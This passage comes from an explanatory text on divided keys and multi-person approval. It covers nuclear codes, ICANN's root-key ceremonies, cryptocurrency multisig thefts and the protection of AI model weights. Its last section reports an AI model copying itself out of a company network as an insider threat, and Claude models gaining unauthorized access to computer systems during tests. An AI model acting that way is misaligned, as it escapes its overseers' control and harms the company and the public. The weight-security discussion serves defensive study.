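If leaders release weapons by mistake, or change their minds, they first have to stop the order. Harvey writes that the American system must be able to end nuclear operations as well as begin them. Commanders can recall bombers on the way to their targets, but they can't recall a missile after launch. Crews that have not yet fired must then lock their weapons again, and they need proof that the order to do so is genuine, since an enemy has reason to send a false one.

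After that, headquarters has to replace whatever the order exposed. If an unlock message had gone to every American missile post, about 90 officers on duty and the staff of the command centres could have read it. The senders and receivers would also need new sealed authenticators. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists recovery and new codes after such a release among the things designers must provide for.

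When teams had to visit every silo, changing a wing's codes took about three weeks, and for much of that time some missiles would have accepted a code that many people knew. With the remote method introduced in 2024, that exposure should last only a single shift.

For bombs and shells that accept several group codes, the amount of recoding depends on which code the president sent. If he had released only one battalion's shells, a team could change just that battalion's code. If he had sent the code for all of Europe, every weapon there would need a new code. Recoding the 7,000 weapons of the early 1960s would have taken 35 teams ten days, with each team recoding 20 weapons a day.

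Headquarters might not get ten quiet days to recode the weapons, because the crisis that led to the release could easily start again. A weapon in the middle of a code change may be unable to respond. Headquarters could recode half the weapons while keeping the other half ready, but the second half would keep the exposed code for longer. If the design allowed it, loading a spare code in peacetime and disabling the old one after a release would be quicker. An enemy who knew that every false alarm led to recoding would have a reason to cause false alarms.

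### Times that nobody has measured

No government has ever released a locked nuclear weapon for use in war. The minutes in the American timeline come from designers, official summaries and retired officers, who know how fast crews work in tests. In a test, the radios usually work, the president is alive, and the crew knows that no missile will leave its silo. A crew that can authenticate and enter a code in one minute during a drill might take five if its members argued about whether the order was real.

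The political delay is even harder to estimate from exercises. Officials playing a prime minister can approve a strike in an afternoon because nobody will die. A real prime minister might refuse to answer or ask for a day to negotiate with Moscow. Washington might then decide not to wait.

Delegation is the least visible of all, because much of Eisenhower's text on it is still secret after more than sixty years. When officials released the rest in 2001, the Defense Department apparently withheld some passages because they related to war plans still in effect.

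## The internet's root signing key: a divided key in public view

The keepers of the internet's root signing key publish the scripts, logs and videos of the meetings at which they use it, so outsiders can check how the divided key works in practice. Outsiders can rarely do this for a divided nuclear code.

The key protects the domain name system, which converts a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists the servers responsible for endings such as .org and .uk. Internet providers and companies run resolvers, computers that look up names for their users, and many resolvers check digital signatures on the answers. The chain of signatures starts with the root key. A thief could use it to sign a false list and, if he could also intercept a victim's traffic, direct the victim to his own server under any name. If the keepers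 lost the key, the system would keep working until the last signatures expired. Resolvers that check signatures would then reject every answer, and their users would lose access to websites and email.

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through an affiliate, which publishes its rules under the older name IANA. Verisign, the company that maintains the list, signs it every day with a working key, and the root key signs only a statement that the working key is genuine. Verisign changes the working key every three months, which is relatively easy, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Changing the root key is hard because every resolver that checks signatures has to update its copy of the public number. Under this arrangement, the root key comes out of its safe only about four times a year,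 and a thief who stole the working key could use it for a few months at most.

### One ceremony

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded meeting at which people create or use a valuable key. ICANN holds its ceremonies at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The El Segundo ceremony on 12 August 2026 was held to sign the working keys for October to December and destroy two old security modules, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62*. The next day was kept in reserve.

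The root key is kept inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without revealing it. The module works only after three of seven smart cards have activated it. Each site has its own seven volunteers, called crypto officers, who control access to the cards. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organizations that are not affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign.

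Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony*, a blog post by a hosting company, describes who does what. Two safe controllers open the room's two safes, one of which contains safe-deposit boxes. Each box needs two keys, one held by the ceremony's administrator and the other by a crypto officer. Three officers take out their cards and activate the module. The module then signs a file from Verisign that contains the public halves of the working keys for the next three months. ICANN sends the signed file back to Verisign, and the cards and the module return to the safes.

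Between ceremonies, the sensitive items stay in tamper-evident enclosures, so the people at the next ceremony can see whether anyone has opened one. An outside auditor and a representative of Verisign attend the ceremonies, and ICANN streams them live. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), by the head of IANA's services, explains that the script lists every step and that anyone with a concern can interrupt. The group may depart from the script if people witness the change and record it.

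A separate group of volunteers protects against the loss of the key. In 2018, PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN* reported that seven keyholders shared a backup. IANA calls them recovery key share holders, and they would be needed only after a disaster, such as the destruction of both sites. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has separate plans for a lost key, a compromised key, closed sites and absent officers.

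### What the officers can prevent

The crypto officers keep the keys to the boxes that hold their cards, but the cards and the security modules stay in ICANN's buildings. When two officers resigned, ICANN had their boxes drilled open. Its staff could therefore, in principle, drill open three boxes and use the root key without any of the officers.

A share in a threshold scheme gives stronger protection, because the other holders can't recover it by drilling. ICANN's arrangement works more like the cover on a sealed authenticator, since drilled boxes and torn bags would be hard to hide at the next ceremony. Davies says that ICANN designs mainly against undetected access, because it can replace the key after a theft it knows about.

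The planners had considered a stricter division. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram of one option, shows several organizations each holding a share of the root key, so that none could use it alone. That plan would have given ICANN far less power to misuse the key, but every signature would have required several organizations to cooperate. The present arrangement depends more on ICANN's honesty and on witnesses who would notice misconduct.

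### A safe that would not open

In the first ten years of ceremonies, ICANN dealt with every problem on the day and never needed the reserve day. On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff tried to replace the lock on a safe with a newer model. The old lock indicated that they had dialled the right combination, but the bolt didn't move.

They could not see inside, so they had to guess what had failed. The safe controller might simply have made a mistake, and the lock makes people wait longer after each wrong attempt. A locksmith drilled into it for about 20 hours over two days, setting off some of the lock's defences. The Register (2020) printed a photograph of him lying on the floor. Davies recalls worrying that the locksmith would tire and that the small group in a windowless room would fall out. The officers also had flights home, and if too many of them left, nobody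 knew when they could meet again.

The fault delayed the ceremony by four days. No website became unreachable, because Verisign did not need the new signatures until 1 April, seven weeks after ICANN had planned to hold the ceremony. The delay used up about 8% of that time.

The three-of-seven rule did not help with this fault. It allows for four absent officers, but all the cards at a site are in one safe. If its door jams, even all seven officers together cannot use the key there. The second site was a better precaution because its safes still worked, though its own officers would have had to travel there.

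### Seven people in April

The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April 2020, to produce the signatures for July to September. By then the pandemic had stopped most travel. ICANN had chosen officers from around the world to make it hard for them to conspire, and Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in a pandemic.

Suppose all seven officers try to attend each ceremony, and each has a 90% chance of arriving. Fewer than three would arrive about once in 5,700 ceremonies. If travel bans cut each officer's chance to 20%, fewer than three would arrive 85% of the time. A single disease can keep all the officers at home, even if they live far apart.

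The rules already allowed staff to hold a ceremony alone in a disaster, but they did not define clearly what counted as one. ICANN's board approved a ranked list of plans on 16 April, set out in ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020):

| Plan | Who could give it up, and when |
|---|---|
| A. Culpeper on 23 April, with three officers present | The affiliate's president, if attendance looked doubtful |
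| B. Another date, with people based in the United States | ICANN's president, if it could not happen by 8 May |
| C. El Segundo, with local staff only | ICANN's board, if it could not happen by 19 June |
| D. Stop signing the root zone | |

Plan B had no margin, because only three of Culpeper's seven officers lived in the United States. Plan D would have required persuading resolver operators everywhere to turn off their signature checks before the signatures expired in July. Some would have missed the message, and their users would have lost service. The more drastic the plan, the more senior the person who had to decide on it, so a tired manager could not have abandoned signing on his own. A government could write rules for the emergency release of an unlock code in the same way, though it would have to allow minutes for the decision, while ICANN allowed weeks.

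ICANN chose plan C. Four of El Segundo's officers sent their credentials ahead to four employees in the Los Angeles area, one more than needed, in case a credential or an employee failed to arrive. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, only seven people were to be in the building. The officers watched by video link and could interrupt.

The plan had drawn objections. On a mailing list in March, Myasoedov (2020) warned that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. His concern was reasonable, because people who worked for ICANN had everything they needed to use the key that day, and the rule about outside officers exists to prevent that. The remaining protection was mainly publicity. The officers knew when ICANN would use their credentials, the public could watch, and an auditor supervised.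 Anyone who wanted to misuse the key would have had to do it on a live broadcast or find another occasion before the credentials went back.

Davies judged the ceremony a success and thought ICANN had kept the community's trust. He ran the operation, so his opinion is not independent, but ICANN did consult the officers, the auditor and network operators before making a decision.

### Signing ahead

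At the same ceremony, ICANN made nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. With three months of signatures, it would have had to hold another ceremony before October, about five months later. The extra signatures moved that deadline to the end of March 2021, about eleven months away.

ICANN did this without making the root key any easier to use. After the ceremony, the key was still in its module and still needed three cards. The only new things outside the module were two signed files, each of which authenticated particular working keys for particular months. Similarly, a company that expects its directors to be away can have them sign three dated cheques to its landlord in advance. A burglar who finds those cheques can't pay himself with them, as he could with a signed blank cheque.

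Signing ahead also let ICANN hold one weakened ceremony instead of three. If it had signed only three months ahead, it might have needed to borrow the officers' credentials again in the summer and the autumn.

Signing keys months in advance does carry a risk. The working key for January 2021 had to exist in April 2020, so a thief had more than eight months to steal it before its first use, and ICANN had already signed a statement that it was genuine. ICANN reduced this risk by keeping the later files and releasing them to Verisign one quarter at a time. Pavez (2020), who managed the keys, announced on 16 November that he had sent the last one. If Verisign had reported a theft in September, ICANN could have destroyed the files it still held and arranged another ceremony. Once a signature is in public use, though, ICANN can't easily withdraw it before its end date. Davies said the choice of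 nine months balanced that danger against the danger of being unable to meet.

### Replacing the root key

ICANN's defence against theft is to replace the key, so protection depends on how well replacement works. ICANN has replaced the key twice, in October 2018 and on 11 October 2026. It generated the latest key in April 2024 and published the public half in January 2025, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Resolvers that update automatically then monitored the new key for 30 days before trusting it. The wait gives people time to notice if a thief has used a stolen root key to introduce a false successor.

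In July 2026 ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had adopted the new key. That figure leaves out resolvers that send no data, and neglected machines are probably more common among them. The ceremony on 12 August produced the signatures for the whole quarter, so the new key's first signatures were presumably ready two months before the change in October.

ICANN announced on 15 October that it had replaced the key as planned, but that it had heard of some affected systems and was still assessing them. The Japanese domain registry, JPRS, relayed the announcement in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). A German trade newsletter, Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, found that Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers were working normally, but also found two complaints on user forums. An administrator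 wrote that servers with older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed names, so emails were stuck. The owner of an ASUS router said that its software had only the old key. Two complaints in the first few days don't show how many people had trouble, but a widespread failure would have been hard to miss.

Those machines failed because nobody had given them a public number, while the secret stayed safe throughout. ICANN can publish its number to the whole world, but it can't make strangers update their routers. The U.S. Air Force has the opposite problem with its missile codes. It owns every silo and can tell whether each has its new code, but it has to keep the code secret while delivering it.

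An emergency replacement would be much harder than this one. ICANN plans to change the key every three years and to publish each successor about two years before it takes over. In that time ICANN could switch early if someone stole the current key, but for about a year in each cycle no widely trusted successor exists. One of those gaps is about to begin. Resolvers still trust the old key, so ICANN could return to it, but it intends to revoke that key on 11 January 2027. Domain Brief reports that ICANN will generate the next key in 2027, and resolvers will then need time before they trust it.

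So far the gap between replacements has been eight years, not three. According to Davies in *Root KSK Updates*, ICANN planned the 2018 replacement for 2017 but postponed it a year because of puzzling data from resolvers. The pandemic disrupted preparations for the next one, and a move to new security modules forced ICANN to abandon a key it had generated in 2023. Each delay may have been sensible, but an organization that seldom replaces a key gets little practice for when it has to replace one quickly.

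### The keys behind website certificates

Certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for the keys of individual websites, have root keys too. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust, and the two groups agree on common rules through an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. An authority must follow a script when it generates its root key, and a qualified auditor must either attend or watch a video of the whole process. At least two trusted people must take part in storing or recovering the key, and outside auditors review the authority every year.

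These rules resemble ICANN's, but most of the people in the room usually work for the authority, and the public normally sees an auditor's report instead of a live broadcast. Browser makers can stop trusting a careless authority, and its customers can then get certificates from another one. The domain name system has only one root, so ICANN can't be replaced this way. But a browser will generally accept a certificate for any website from any authority on its list, so a thief can target the authority with the weakest security.

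### Months of notice

ICANN starts planning a ceremony six months ahead. It knows the date, the place and what the key will sign, so it can book flights for the officers and keep a day in reserve. In the American nuclear timeline, the missiles left their silos only six minutes before the enemy's warheads arrived. A jammed safe delayed ICANN by four days without harm, but a similar fault would have kept some of those missiles in their silos.

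A president also can't safely sign a nuclear order ahead of time. ICANN can sign a statement in April about a working key for January because the statement will still be as true and as limited in January. A president doesn't know in April whether he will want to attack anyone in January, and if he signed a launch order in advance, whoever kept it could use it to start a war. Eisenhower accepted that danger when he gave his commanders authority beforehand.

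ICANN's reliance on detection would also not be enough for a weapon. If the witnesses in August find that someone drilled three boxes in June, ICANN can replace the key and people can stop trusting what the thief signed. The discovery would come too late if the boxes had held a bomb's unlock code.

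## How divided keys have failed: lost shares and deceived signers

ICANN's divided key has kept working despite a jammed safe and a pandemic, but other organizations' divided keys have failed. In 2025 a society of cryptographers could not decrypt the results of its own election. Between 2022 and 2026 thieves took well over $2 billion from three cryptocurrency businesses that relied on several signatures to protect their customers' money.

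### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs the main academic conferences on cryptography. In 2025 it held an election for seven posts, with a committee of three who also served as trustees of the key that would decrypt the result (IACR, 2025). The association used Helios, a web-based voting system that adds up votes while they are still encrypted.

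In *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Bernhard explains that Helios does this by multiplying the encrypted ballots together. If a yes vote is 2 and a no vote is 1, ballots of yes, no and yes multiply to 4, which is 2 × 2, so there were two yes votes. The voters' browsers hide the ballots by multiplying them by random numbers, here 6, 10 and 7, and publish 12, 10 and 14. Anyone can multiply these to get 1,680, but finding the total requires dividing by 420, the product of the random numbers.

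Each trustee's secret supplies one factor of 420, say 12, 5 and 7. If the first two trustees pool their factors, they can reduce the encrypted total only to 28. That result is consistent with no yes votes if the missing factor is 28, one if it is 14, or two if it is 7. The real system uses remainders of very large numbers, but there too, two dishonest trustees could not read the total or anyone's ballot. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

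Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees supplied their parts of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement that Gutmann copied to a cryptography mailing list (*When your security is too secure*, 2025). It cancelled the election and started a new one on 21 November with the same candidates. Turner reported that the second vote would run until 20 December (*Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*), so the lost key delayed the election by about five weeks. Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association promised clearer written procedures for managing keys.

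It also changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. When Schneier reported the change on his blog, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), one reader asked whether it defeated the original purpose, since two trustees could now collude. Another proposed requiring three of five trustees. That looks better, because two dishonest trustees still couldn't decrypt the result on their own, and the result would survive the loss of two keys. If each trustee had a 2% chance of losing a key, the result would be lost about 6% of the time under the original rule and less than 0.01% of the time under a three-of-five rule.

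The strict rule may not have been entirely the association's choice. One of the podcast's hosts said that Helios did not support a two-of-three rule, although Bernhard thought that modified versions did. Even without new software, Yung could have kept a second copy of his key in a sealed envelope. This would have given a thief a second place to find the key, but it would not have made it easier for the other trustees to decrypt anything without him.

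Baker (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, replied on the mailing list that it was no wonder American generals had used eight zeros as a launch code, since they didn't trust a complex system. The generals and the cryptographers had a similar fear of being locked out, but the generals' remedy was much cruder than a spare share because every crew knew the zeros. The cryptographers could also ask everyone to vote again, while a government that can't unlock its weapons during an attack may not be able to try again.

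### Nine validators and one company

Ronin is a network that the company Sky Mavis built for its online game, Axie Infinity. Players moved cryptocurrency between Ronin and Ethereum, a much larger network, through a "bridge" that held their deposits and paid them out. Nine computers called validators each had a key for approving payments, and the bridge paid out when five of them signed.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, an attacker deceived one of the company's employees with a targeted message, got into its systems and gained access to all four. The attacker then got the fifth signature needed through the same systems. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that in November 2021 the Axie DAO, a separate organization associated with the game, had let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf to cope with a rush of users. The arrangement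 ended in December, but nobody removed the permission.

On 23 March 2022 the attacker used the five signatures to withdraw 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million digital dollars in two transactions. CSA Singapore's *Linked By An Unstable Bridge* puts the loss at $614 million, and Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* puts it at $625 million. The company had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals, and it discovered the theft six days later, when a user complained that he couldn't take out 5,000 ether. The FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

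Breaking into one company, Sky Mavis, was enough to get signatures from five of the nine validators, so the chance of getting all five was the chance of breaking into that company. If each validator had instead had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, an attacker would have got at least five about once in 80 million tries. Sky Mavis blamed the small number of validators. CSA Singapore, the country's cyber security agency, blamed poor governance, which seems closer to the truth. A hundred validators would have been no safer if one company could sign for enough of them. A list of who could sign for whom would have exposed the problem without any new machines.

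Sky Mavis had settled on five because some validators kept falling behind the network, and a higher threshold would have held up payments. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight of nine. That made theft harder, but any two slow machines could now stop every withdrawal. The company then added validators and introduced a sliding scale, which Ronin announced when the bridge reopened at the end of June:

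| Size of withdrawal | Signatures required | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 70% of validators | None |
| $1 million to $10 million | 90% of validators | None |
| $10 million or more | 90% of validators | A person reviews it, within a seven-day process |

With 20 validators, up to six could be out of action without stopping small payments, but no more than two without stopping payments of over $1 million. The bridge also got a daily limit of $50 million on withdrawals, excluding those that a person reviewed.

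The repairs kept the bridge closed for three months. Sky Mavis repaid its users with help from a $150 million investment, but 56,000 ether belonging to the Axie DAO stayed missing.

The bridge failed again in 2024, when an upgrade caused it to misread the number of votes it needed. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, someone withdrew about $12 million, the most the bridge would release in a single transaction. It also reported that the bridge stopped about 40 minutes after the withdrawal was discovered. The signature rule had failed completely, so the limit on each transaction probably saved most of the money.

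### Three people approve the wrong transaction

Unlike the Ronin attacker, who needed control of the signers' computers, the thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 got the exchange's own staff to sign. The FBI (2025) put Bybit's loss at about $1.5 billion and again blamed North Korea.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three authorized people to approve each payment. These people prepared and reviewed payments on a web page from another company, Safe, then approved them on small devices that held their keys. The theft occurred during a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

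*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the method from the altered web page. The attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to plant code in the page. The code did nothing until one of Bybit's signers started a transfer from that wallet. It then saved a copy of the genuine request and sent a different one to the signing device. After the signer approved the false request, the code put the genuine one back on record next to the new signature. The next signer would therefore see the transfer he expected, and the code would deceive him in the same way.

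Bybit's wallet was a short program on the Ethereum network that looked up the address of a longer program and followed its rules. The false request called a function named "transfer" with an amount of zero, but the function replaced that address with the address of the attackers' program. The wallet then followed the attackers' rules, so they could empty it without further signatures from Bybit.

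Some signing devices can display the parts of a request, and a very careful signer using one might have noticed that one field contained a 1 where an ordinary payment has a 0. The rest was a long string of characters that nobody could read. Bybit had approved a genuine transaction with a 1 in that field in January, so even a signer who spotted the digit might not have worried. Signers whose devices couldn't display the parts would have been approving the request blind.

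The planted code disappeared from Safe's page two minutes after the theft, according to Sikder (2025) in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. Investigators therefore had to confirm it from copies that browsers had stored.

The three approvals provided much less protection than they appeared to, because all three signers relied on the same web page. If Bybit had required five, the page's code could have deceived the other two as well. The signers failed together, much as the airmen with the informal checklist had in 2007. A false order with matching codes would also deceive both officers of a missile crew.

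Safe later changed its servers to reject any request that doesn't match its signature. That blocks this trick, but attackers who control the page could still show signers something false. Rivas and colleagues recommend devices that display requests in readable form, and a simpler wallet program that can make only ordinary payments. They also suggest that an internal service could have checked each transaction against set rules. The attackers could easily have bypassed such a service on its own, because the wallet accepted a signed request no matter who submitted it, and they submitted this one themselves. To be effective, the service would need its own signing key, and the wallet would have to require its signature.

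### Signatures kept for later

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana network, had a five-member Security Council, and any two members could change the platform's rules. On 1 April 2026 an attacker used two members' signatures to take control. Drift described this as "a novel attack involving durable nonces" (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million*). The article reported a loss of $280 million, and other estimates are about $285 million.

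A signed Solana transaction normally expires soon if nobody submits it. A durable nonce removes the time limit, which helps people who can't all sign at once. According to BlockSec, a security firm, the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to persuade two council members to sign harmful instructions in advance, then kept the signatures until he was ready. Unlike ICANN's advance signatures, which covered set dates and a known purpose, these had no time limit, and the council members didn't know what they were authorizing.

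Drift replaced the council's signing arrangement on 27 March, which should have made any earlier signatures useless. But Four Pillars, a research firm, reports that the attacker also compromised signers in the new group, so the method that deceived the first group evidently still worked.

The takeover took only two transactions. The attacker then made the platform accept a worthless token as security for loans, inflated its price, loosened the limits on withdrawals and borrowed real assets against it. He emptied the accounts in less than 12 minutes, according to QuillAudits' *Drift Protocol $285M Multisig Exploit (Explained)* (2026).

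The evidence about Drift is thinner than for Bybit. BlockSec wrote before Drift had published a full account and relied mostly on public transaction records, which show which keys signed and when, but not what the council members saw or believed. Four Pillars refers to compromised keys, but EtherWorld's *$280M Lost in Drift Protocol Hack* found no proof that anyone had stolen the secrets behind them. Most of these accounts favour deception as the explanation. In the first days, experts suspected North Korea but had not confirmed its involvement.

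### Buying safety with time

The most direct remedy for signers who can't see what they are signing is a second, independent display. Each signer could decode the request on a separate computer, with software from a different supplier, and read the destination and amount to the others by phone. If that took five minutes each, three signers working in turn would need 15 minutes. An exchange moving money between its own wallets can spare that time, but an American missile crew has about two minutes to authenticate an order and prepare its missiles.

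A waiting period between approving a change and making it helps only if somebody is watching. BlockEden.xyz's *Drift Protocol's $285M Exploit Used a Legitimate Solana Feature*, a post on a vendor's forum, notes that Drift's council had no such period. A day's wait would have given Drift time to notice that it was about to lose control. It would not have saved Ronin in 2022, because nobody checked for six days. Waiting periods also hold up honest staff who need to fix a fault quickly. One compromise is to let a single person stop payments immediately but make everyone wait before restarting them, although a dishonest employee could then halt the business.

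Expiring signatures would have forced Drift's attacker to act within minutes of deceiving the second signer. But they would also have required all the council members to be available at about the same time, an inconvenience that durable nonces were meant to remove.

Spending limits slow down only large payments. Under Ronin's limit of $50 million a day, a thief with enough keys who kept each withdrawal below $10 million would have needed 13 days to take $614 million. The thief could have taken $300 million in the six days before Sky Mavis noticed, though honest users would probably have complained sooner because the daily limit was used up. A limit also gives little protection if thieves can easily change it. Bybit's thieves replaced the program that contained the wallet's rules, and Drift's thieves loosened the limits before they took anything. Changing a limit should therefore require more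 signatures, or a longer wait, than making a payment within it.

Spare shares let the other holders act without waiting for a missing one. With a spare, the cryptographers would not have needed a second election. But spares also let a thief ignore the holders he can't reach. Ronin required only five of nine signatures so that slow machines wouldn't delay payments, and its attacker never needed the other four.

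## Two-person approval for access to AI model weights

A trained AI model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that a company's computers use whenever the model answers a question. The company can't lock the weights in a safe, because its computers need them all day. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the company can't monitor its use or enforce any rules. Some companies therefore require a second person to approve an employee's access to the weights.

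*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, explains why the weights are worth stealing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and training Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. A thief would pay only to run the stolen model, which for models of this kind costs less than half a cent per 750 words.

A stolen copy of the weights also keeps working. The U.S. Air Force can change a leaked unlock code and ICANN can replace a stolen root key, but a company can't disable weights on someone else's computers. Using a model without permission does less lasting damage than copying its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key for sending requests to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its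 bioweapon filters off*, Mythos Preview had been accessible to them for about two weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. It could not have done that if the contractors had copied the weights.

### Thieves, employees and the model itself

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. The 2026 report presumably doesn't count those leaks as thefts. A careful thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, so a company might not notice a theft, or might notice and not disclose it.

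Employees are a harder problem than outsiders because they already have some access. RAND points out that a foreign spy can hide who he is. He can tell an employee who worries about the pace of AI that leaking the weights would help slow it down, or tell one who dislikes secrecy that leaking them would make the company more open. Intelligence agencies can also train people to become strong candidates for sensitive jobs. If access requires two people, the spy has to recruit a second employee or get the first to deceive a colleague.

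The third possible thief is an AI system working inside the company. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe a model that might copy itself out of the company's network as a distinct form of insider threat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems without authorization during tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfiguration gave the models access to the internet. The incidents are evidence that a model can break into computers, but not that any model has tried to steal its own weights.

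### A request, an approver and a time limit

In July 2023 Anthropic recommended that AI companies adopt multi-party authorization, a technical rule that an action proceeds only after two or more people approve it. Nobody has permanent access to critical systems under this design. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason, and gets access for a limited time. Large technology companies already worked this way.

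OpenBao's *Support control groups for authorizing paths* proposes a way to require approval for access to items in OpenBao, a program that stores passwords and keys. Vault Enterprise, a commercial program, already has this feature. An administrator first attaches a rule to a protected item, naming the groups that may approve access, the number of approvals required and the time limit. When someone requests the item, the program prepares its answer but seals it, and gives the requester a token that will open it once there are enough approvals. An approver gets a separate reference number, which shows who is asking and for what but doesn't open the seal, so the approver never sees the secret. The program records the name of each person who approves and the time.

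A hardware security module can make the rule harder to evade. Weights are too large to pass through such a device conveniently, so a company would encrypt them with a short key and keep that key in the module. Suppose a researcher has to move a model to a new group of computers. Her request names the model, the computers and a four-hour window, and she and a colleague each sign it. The module checks the two signatures and the time, then releases the key to those computers only. Someone who steals the encrypted file or one signer's device still can't read the weights.

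### Ways round the rule

Anyone who can edit the approval rule can get around it. OpenBao's proposal says that people may not approve their own requests, but its sample rule contains a setting that would let them. An administrator could turn that setting on, take what they wanted and turn it off again. To prevent this, changing the rule should require at least as many approvals as a request made under it, and the module should reject any new rule that the existing approvers haven't signed.

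Exceptions to two-person approval are another way to reach the weights, and each one requires fewer people. Most companies need some, for instance to repair a fault at night when no approver is awake. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the company's next steps.

The largest gap in two-person approval is in the computers that run the model. They need the weights in usable form, so the weights stay unencrypted in the chips' memory while the model is serving customers. An intruder who took control of one of these computers would not need anyone's approval to access the weights.

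A nuclear bomb can stay locked for thirty years, and its code has to be readable only for the few minutes in which a crew uses it. RAND assumes that commercial models have to be available online almost all the time, so the lock on their weights is normally open. Two-person approval can control which people get near the weights, but the machines that run the models need some other protection.

One candidate is confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on the computer's main processor, and manufacturers don't claim that the protection withstands physical attacks on the hardware.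 *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes special hardware to protect weights where confidential computing isn't strong enough.

The size of the weights makes them harder to steal. A twelve-digit unlock code fits in a text message, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours. If the company limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, copying them would take about six months, and somebody would probably notice. Anthropic had a preliminary version of such limits in May 2025. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about the idea. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and seriously hamper legitimate users.

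Neither a size limit nor a second approver protects the ideas behind a model. RAND notes in a later report that research insights are in documents, code and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation.

### RAND's security levels

For a report on securing AI model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker. The report identifies 38 kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm of one of the report's co-authors. The first two levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. Level 2 isn't meant to stop insiders, and approval by several people first appears at level 3.

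| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Multi-party authorization, fewer people with access, software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers of security |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

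Level 5 also calls for an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any backup method of retrieving a key. This removes a route for thieves, but it means a company could lose a key for good, as the cryptographers did in their election. A company that lost the only key to a model could train a replacement, but that would take many months and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND would also accept some loss of service, since engineers at level 5 couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault.

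These levels are recommendations, and RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to make level 5 reachable by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Two people would have to authorize operations on the most sensitive weights or on the keys that protect them, and at least one would need the highest of five internal clearances. Technical controls would enforce this, either by splitting a secret between the two or through an approval system like OpenBao's. Two cleared people would also have to be present at all times wherever the company stores or processes the weights, and anyone without the clearance would need an escort.

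That is close to the Air Force's rules for a missile post. But the authors doubt that a private company can vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and they leave open whether governments will have to help. The document is only a proposal, at version 0.1. The authors thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for contributing, but note that the two don't necessarily endorse all of it.

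### What the companies have promised

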